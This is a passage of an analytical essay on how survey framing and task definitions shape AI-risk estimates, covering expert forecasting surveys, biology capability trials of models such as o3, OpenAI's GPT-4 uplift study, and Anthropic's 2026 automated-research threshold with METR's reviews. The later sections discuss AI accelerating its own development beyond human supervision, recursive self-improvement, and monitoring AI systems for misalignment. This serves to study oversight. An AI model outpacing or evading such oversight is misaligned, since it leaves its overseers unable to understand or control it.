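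The institute asked the experts on the LEAP panel to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. The institute did not ask how likely each scenario was, but the first version of the report presented these figures as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

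Within days, a critic objected to the words "best match", among other things, in an Effective Altruism Forum post entitled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. An expert who expected no progress would still have to predict votes for the slow scenario, because the survey offered no slower one, so the 28% covers far more than the scenario describes. One of the report's authors agreed that the institute should always mention this qualification when it presents the results.

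The critic later added that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict a vote share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake. Both would write down 26%, although the first sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and the second sees none. The predicted vote share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right.

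By 2 December the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Correcting the description could not fix the data, because some experts had probably misread the question in the same way as the people who wrote up the results. At least one respondent admitted misreading it. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded another question, about AI tutoring in schools, because of "substantial misinterpretation".

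The institute asked the unusual question so that it could score each expert's prediction. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. A direct question about probability would have been clearer but harder to score, and the institute could have asked both. The dispute affected only one of the report's 18 questions.

The critic's original complaint remains unresolved. The institute called an ambitious scenario "slow", which may have led experts to treat large advances as the minimum to expect. The author replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that three short scenarios can't cover every possibility. AI models now often finish software tasks of the length the scenario describes, which weakens the complaint for software, though not for household robots. But even if the scenario was realistic,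 its label could still have influenced people's answers. To test this, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different lowest scenario. The author said it planned framing tests of this kind.

The dispute involved two of the three effects. Replacing a probability with a share of votes changed what the experts were estimating. The label "slow" would be a framing effect, if it had any effect.

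### What the survey is about

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the choice of questions in the AI Impacts survey. He told *Scientific American* in early 2024 that many of them came from the perspective of people who fear that AI will end humanity. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, which not every researcher accepts. On this view, the choice of topics promotes a concern before anyone answers, and careful wording can't correct for that.

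Grace and colleagues respond to a related worry, that people who are anxious about AI were more eager to take part. They paid respondents, revealed little about the survey's content in the invitation and found similar response rates in most groups. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that is smarter than people. This is decent evidence about who answered the survey, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions.

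A better reply to him is that the survey asked a wide range of questions. It covered extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones, and it asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. None of these requires a machine that outperforms people at everything. Respondents could also add a scenario of their own.

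Only 115 respondents added anything to the list. It may have been nearly complete, or people may rarely add to a list in the middle of a long survey. Either way, the people who wrote the list kept most of the control over it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI, funded the survey. That doesn't make any answer wrong, but a funder concerned mainly with jobs or discrimination would probably have paid for a different list.

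Dietterich's objection is strong as a criticism of the survey's coverage but weaker as a claim that the topics changed people's opinions. The extra example about bias was a small test of the second claim, and it made no difference. Leaving out a topic still does harm because a survey team can't recover answers to questions it didn't ask, whereas it can average the results from two wordings or publish the results for two definitions side by side.

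### Which effects carry over to capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a machine does, so it might seem safe from these problems. It is safe from only part of them.

The choice of topics limits what a risk assessment can find, just as it does in a survey. A developer that tests its model only on biology learns nothing about the model's hacking ability, however well it designs the tests. This is true even if no human judge is biased.

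The definition of the event also affects the results of tests. Suppose a model completes each of ten steps in a project 90% of the time. If it has to get all ten right in a row, with nobody to correct it and each step independent of the others, it succeeds only 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, of the time. The same model can look nearly ready or far from it, depending on whether the tester defines success by the step or by the whole project. The survey respondents who estimated tasks and occupations may have disagreed over something similar, but here the two results come from measurement rather than opinion.

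Framing effects in the strict sense occur only when someone has to make a judgment. If a computer checks a model's answers against a key, the score is the same whether the developer reports it as 5% or as 1 in 20. Rewording the instructions can change a model's score, but testers can run every wording on a fresh copy of the same model and publish the spread of scores. Researchers can't test a person this way, because the person remembers the first question.

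Most assessments still rely on human judgment at some point. Experts grade a participant's plan or estimate how closely a harmless task resembles a dangerous one, and Anthropic once surveyed 16 of its own staff about what a model could do. People also word the final conclusion, such as "very low but not negligible" in Anthropic's February report. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's test may have meant something similar about the risk of extinction both when they wrote 5% and when they wrote 1 in 15 million.

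## How task definition changes the result of a dangerous-capability test

In 2025, several teams tested whether AI models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, could help people do dangerous work in biology. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because the teams defined different tasks. In one test, o3 did better than almost every specialist. In another, novices who had o3 and similar models finished no more laboratory work than novices who had only the web. Anyone who knew just one of these results would have a badly incomplete idea of the danger.

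### Three studies of the same generation of models

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can solve practical laboratory problems. Researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* gives the results for 322 questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists also answered questions in their own specialities, and could use the web but not AI or help from colleagues.

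*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them frontier AI models as well as the web. The other half had the web with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody told them how to do the tasks. The main measure of success was finishing all three core tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial.

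Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, also studied novices, but on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task, either with or without models.

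| Study | Who did the work | Compared with | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3 alone | Virologists with the web | A fully correct answer | 43.8% against 22.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with models, in a laboratory | Novices with the web | Finishing three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79 (95% range 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with models, at a computer | Novices with the web | Accuracy on the problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) |

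### Why the results can all be true

The virology test begins with a question that an expert has already written in the right terms, with the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that many novices lacked the background to do this. The computer study also suggests this, since models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

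Some of what the novices needed to learn was also easier to pick up by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten of the people with access to AI models never uploaded an image to one. Over the weeks, the group with AI access became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without it became more convinced that models would have helped them.

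A virologist who scores 22% on the test could presumably finish laboratory tasks that defeated nearly all of Active Site's novices. So o3 can outscore virologists on the test and still be unable to help a novice work at their level in the laboratory.

The scoring of the virology test makes the gap between o3 and the experts look large. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer has to pick out every true one. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently. They will get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will get 44%, so a modest advantage on single statements doubles the score. This strict scoring is reasonable because one wrong belief can ruin an experiment in troubleshooting, but a test that gave marks for each statement would have shown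 a smaller gap.

In the laboratory trial, the strict definition of success left very few successes to compare. Only four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them finished the core tasks, while the team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models doubled the odds of finishing.

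Measuring smaller steps changes the result. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, on 21 of them, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. They also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. However, finding "no significant difference" on that measure does not show that the models made no difference.

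### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

One interpretation of the laboratory trial was that the need for hands-on skill protects the public, because a chatbot can't teach that skill. To check this, SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat logs. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a point in one task where participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set before doing anything by hand.

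The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and later used the wrong ones. When the researchers instead counted what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the completion rate to 41%. Changing the definition of success at this one early step attributed much of the failure to the models' advice rather than the novices' manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials could find more uplift.

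Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory skill gives. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic techniques in weeks, even unsupervised, and that only the judgment needed for unfamiliar problems takes years. The trial gives this some support, since 55% of the novices with only the web grew cells successfully, more than the team had expected. However, only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. If Jia and colleagues are right, the trial's eight-week limit matters a great deal, because a patient attacker could practise for a year.

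*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is a fair summary of the 2025 results but a weaker guide to current models, because the laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Developers still use the virology test, which is quick to run on a new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results only for the questions that don't need images and warns against treating them as results for the whole test.

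### How a statistical cut-off can hide a difference

An older study shows how much can depend on the rule for interpreting a result. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4, then the company's leading model, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the web, and the rest had only the web. Participants answered questions about stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive, because no difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

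The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false alarms when a team runs many tests. If a team measures ten independent things, none of which the model affects, the usual 5% cut-off gives it a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. The correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, each difference has to meet a cut-off of 0.5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%.

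Suppose 50 people with a model average 6 points out of 10 and 50 people without it average 5, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear a little over 1% of the time. The gap is therefore significant at the 5% cut-off, which applies if the team tested only accuracy, but not at the 0.5% cut-off, which applies if accuracy was one of ten things it tested.

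The stricter rule also makes it easier to miss a real danger. If the true gap is one point, a trial of this size will detect it about 70% of the time with the 5% cut-off, but less than 40% with the 0.5% cut-off. Only a larger trial could reduce both kinds of error at once.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objected that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He thought it suits a search through many unrelated outcomes without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably innocent but led OpenAI to understate the risk. According to press coverage quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, OpenAI called the gain in total accuracy across all participants "statistically significant" in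 a footnote to its report. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought OpenAI's conclusion might go further than its results allowed.

Marcus has a good point about the hypothesis, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in advance. A critic who picks one measure after seeing all the results brings back the problem the correction is meant to solve. A more basic objection is that a strict cut-off protects different people here than in a drug trial. In a drug trial, it protects patients from a company that wants to announce an effect. When a developer tests its own model for danger, an effect is bad news for the developer, so a strict cut-off protects it from a false alarm while other people bear more of the risk that the test misses a real danger. Rudner argued in the 1950s that the evidence scientists demand should depend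 on how bad a mistake would be, and his argument fits this case closely.

Active Site, by contrast, did not correct for testing four individual tasks, because it considered each a separate skill and thought a correction would be too conservative. In its cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded, against 42 of 76 without them. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 5.9%, just above the 5% cut-off. Among the people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64, and the probability fell to 2.5%. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the cut-off to 1.25%, and neither result would have met it.

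Counting every participant keeps the groups as random assignment made them, while counting only regular attenders shows what happens when people persist, as a determined attacker would. Hong and colleagues published both results, so readers can choose between them.

A developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. The range for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no help and a more than doubled likelihood of success. The decision therefore depends on whether the developer must prove danger or rule it out, as in the invented trial with three groups of trainees.

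### Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

A test is valid if it measures what researchers say it measures, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied both ideas to the first version of Anthropic's framework. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from things it can observe, such as test scores. A precise score is of little use if it is only weakly linked to the risk.

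*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability they wanted to measure, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities, so the review can't show how good the biology tests are, but it suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

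A test's validity also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The virology test is good evidence about whether a model can troubleshoot, but much weaker evidence about whether a novice could use that ability. Active Site's trial is good evidence about novices who have eight weeks and a well-stocked laboratory. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little information about whether those novices could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

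A test also gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because people might get more out of the same model with more practice or better software around it. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), adds that outsiders may need months to develop the tools that make a new model more useful.

A trial that gives a lower bound on a model's ability can still overstate the danger. Active Site's participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because they were given a laboratory and materials, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. But they were also forbidden to study at home or ask anyone for help, which made the task harder. The co-author says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

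If a test can only show the least that a model can do, a developer that wants to rule out danger needs the model to fail at something fairly easy. Biology benchmarks used to be such a test, because a model that knew much less than an expert was unlikely to be much use to an attacker. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. The developer has therefore lost its simplest evidence that a model is safe, although a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Until better evidence is available, the developer must decide what to assume.

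### What better methods can settle

A developer could accept all of this and conclude that it needs better tests, with no change in who chooses them. Active Site's trial is good evidence for that view. The team registered its main measure before the work started and kept the people assessing samples from knowing who had used AI. It lowered the pass mark for one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but it did so before anyone knew how the two groups compared. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies under scrutiny, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the team published the weaknesses of the results along with the results themselves.

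Methods like these reduce disagreement about facts. Before the trial, experts differed widely on how well novices would do with only the web. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of these novices would finish the core tasks, compared with 27% of novices who also had models. Both predictions were far too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts.

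*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word alone doesn't specify how a study works, what quantity it estimates or in which direction the effect runs. If developers always stated the participants, the comparison and the success criterion with each result, people would spend less time arguing over results that don't conflict. Testers could also publish an estimate with its full range instead of just calling the result significant or not, which would make disputes like the one over GPT-4 much less heated.

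Some disagreements would remain even after all of these improvements. Active Site's trial directly tested one threat model, a novice working alone. A larger and longer trial would give better evidence about novices but little about a team of trained biologists, whom AI might help in different ways. According to the METR post, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Because trials are this expensive and slow, nobody will test every plausible attacker soon, so somebody has to choose which ones to test first.

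Because a good trial takes time, someone must also choose how to test the models released in the meantime. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were working. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quick benchmarks for models released in between. This would be practical for a company that can tighten a model's safeguards later, but not for one that lets anyone download the model's weights. It also means accepting that the public may face a higher risk for a few months before a trial detects it. The co-author thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That view is reasonable, but a better trial couldn't establish that the people exposed to the risk ought to agree with it.

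Trials also cannot establish how much uplift should count as alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Further trials might show that the true figure is higher or lower, but not at what point the added risk becomes too much for a developer to impose on everyone else.

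## How one company worded, revised and judged its threshold for automated AI research

When developers word a capability threshold, they decide for themselves how much capability is too much. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good example because in 2026 the company reworded it, twice published a judgement on whether its models had reached it, and let METR check both judgements. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

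Automated AI research is a less direct danger than a biological attack. If AI models do much of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it. Anthropic warned in the same investor filing that it might lose sight of processes that become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

### From one junior researcher to the whole company's pace

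At the start of 2026, Anthropic was still testing whether a model could replace one person. To assess Claude Opus 4.6, it asked staff whether the model could be a "drop-in" substitute for an L4, an entry-level researcher at the company. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued more broadly that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in several important fields. It used AI research as an early sign for the other fields because its staff understand AI research best.

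Anthropic reworded the threshold before its August report. The policy now in force, which Anthropic dates to 8 July, gives two ways to meet it, as Zinner describes. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. AI's own contribution to research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

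The two wordings need different kinds of evidence. A tester can give one model a junior researcher's tasks and see how it does. Measuring a company's pace requires looking across a series of models and estimating how fast they would have improved without AI's help. The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which mattered little when the question was about replacing one person.

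Anthropic also notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has made a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose that in an ordinary year larger training runs and better ideas each contribute one unit of progress. Doubling the pace would require four units. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, larger training runs still contribute one unit, so researchers must produce ideas three times as fast to contribute the other three.

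They also need computing power to test those ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the output of ideas rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the output therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of a speed-up and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In the example with one unit from each source, making researchers five times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.6 times. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore be reached long before Anthropic's threshold.

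### The survey behind the February report

By February, Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what the models were unable to do. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed this part of the report in the spring, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

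The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who saw a 1% chance and people who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box, so even if everyone had ticked it, the result could not have shown that the chance was small.

This matters for a report that concludes the risk is "very low". Suppose, roughly, that a model with this ability would lead to a catastrophe one time in a hundred. If the survey shows only that the chance the model has the ability is below 50%, the overall risk could be almost 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200. METR recommended either letting people write in any percentage or adding an answer such as "under 1%", which would lower that ceiling to 1 in 10,000.

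The survey's wording also leaned toward one answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could make some employees more likely to understate the model's capabilities. The effect is only suspected, because nobody gave half the staff a neutral version for comparison.

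Five of the 16 people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, because the question was easy to misread, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had answered "unlikely" because they misread the question, the follow-up would not have found the error. METR had no reason to think that anyone put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

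One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet it wrote in the report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR considered that inaccurate. Fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer. METR's updated review leaves out this complaint because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, but METR recommends that readers use the original review.

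METR classed the survey's title and table, the follow-up messages and the small sample as minor issues. The significant issues were the lack of a lower answer and METR's doubt that employees can judge such things at all, which came from its own trials of how AI affects programmers' work. METR also found a problem with the argument that no survey could fix. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research enormously without doing all of it. For example, models might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction.

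Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any credible claim, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

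This was a sound way to judge Opus 4.6 in April, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because the public hasn't yet spent months using that model. A model kept inside the company never gets that public use, but it could still speed up AI research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic applied the reworded threshold in its second risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The company also judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

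METR also read a private version of the report, which was worded less definitely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures meant to show a change early) implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

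At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in one year and 354 days, eleven days short of a doubling. No measure of AI progress is nearly precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "less than two" was arithmetically correct but a poor description of what Anthropic knew. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In Anthropic's defence, it believed the true figure was probably lower, and a threshold has to be set somewhere. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the decision was.

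METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. METR nevertheless judged that the evidence left it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

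These conclusions are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which is supposed to go off while the danger is still small. The dispute over wording and rounding therefore affected whether Anthropic had "crossed" its line, but both sides agreed on how dangerous the July models were.

The verdict still matters because it partly determines whether Anthropic's rule requires an outside review. A verdict of "not crossed" can leave that review up to the company, but METR reviewed the August report anyway.

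### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

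Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. The estimates below, including the one from the August report, depend heavily on what is counted.

| What the estimate covers | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
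| Anthropic's models on the index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers on the index | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Anthropic staff rating their own speed at work | About 12 times |

Staff gave the figure of 12 in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also concerns individual productivity rather than the company's progress. If Cotra's arithmetic is about right, the two figures are compatible, because doubling the overall pace would take a labour speed-up of around ten times. But their agreement only weakly supports either figure, since Cotra's estimate is very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

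The lower figure for all developers is harder to explain. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, and measuring from a slow period makes any later improvement look larger. The choice of period matters for the threshold because the policy includes a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic achieved before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may not be that period.

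The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one unusually strong model caused a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before. Adding recent models that Anthropic had used only internally made this explanation less convincing and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

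Anthropic's policy also requires judging what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that by October 2026 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

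Even if everyone accepted these figures, the result would depend on the baseline. Suppose research moves at exactly twice the old pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times (2 divided by 1.2) as fast as it would have without AI. According to Zinner, the policy calls for both comparisons. Cotra's short summary of the threshold mentions only the pace before AI contributed much, while the August report compared the company's research with how fast it would have gone without AI.

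### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, and Zinner traced the changes through successive versions of its filing for a stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. In the amended filing, it also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

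On 6 November, the day after METR's studies appeared, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public figures showed capabilities improving about twice as fast over the previous year, and METR thought AI was the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra read those two findings as meeting the policy's conditions. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and was not speaking for METR.

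Cotra and the researchers who leaned towards "not crossed" may differ partly because they looked at different periods. The researchers were judging the models of 15 July, while Cotra used data up to October, and a company just short of a doubling in July could have passed it by then. The remaining disagreement is about how firm the evidence has to be. The central estimate of 1.9 is below a doubling, but its range extends well above it. That is enough to count the threshold as crossed if it is meant as an early warning that a doubling is plausible, but not if it requires proof of one.

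Four days later Anthropic also concluded that it had met the threshold, but for a different reason. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because the speed condition applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

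It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time a finished model shows that progress has sped up, it is too late to take precautions during the research that produced it. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

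Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave the company's most direct public response to METR in a post quoted by Brinsa. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched their own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

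This argument has some force, because publishing evidence about what speeds up AI research could speed it up elsewhere, which the threshold is meant to warn about. However, while METR could share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers therefore have to trust a company that wrote the question, judged the answer and chose which evidence they could see, with METR as the only outside check.

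It is less clear what Anthropic must now do than whether it met the threshold. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". The plans Zinner describes include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing models more systematically for misalignment. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

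*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause does not by itself stop the company's own researchers from using those models, and this threshold is mostly about internal use. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

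The agreement that risk was low applied only to the models Anthropic had in July, and left largely open where a doubled pace might lead. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, because if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. However, much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

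### Why Anthropic changed the question

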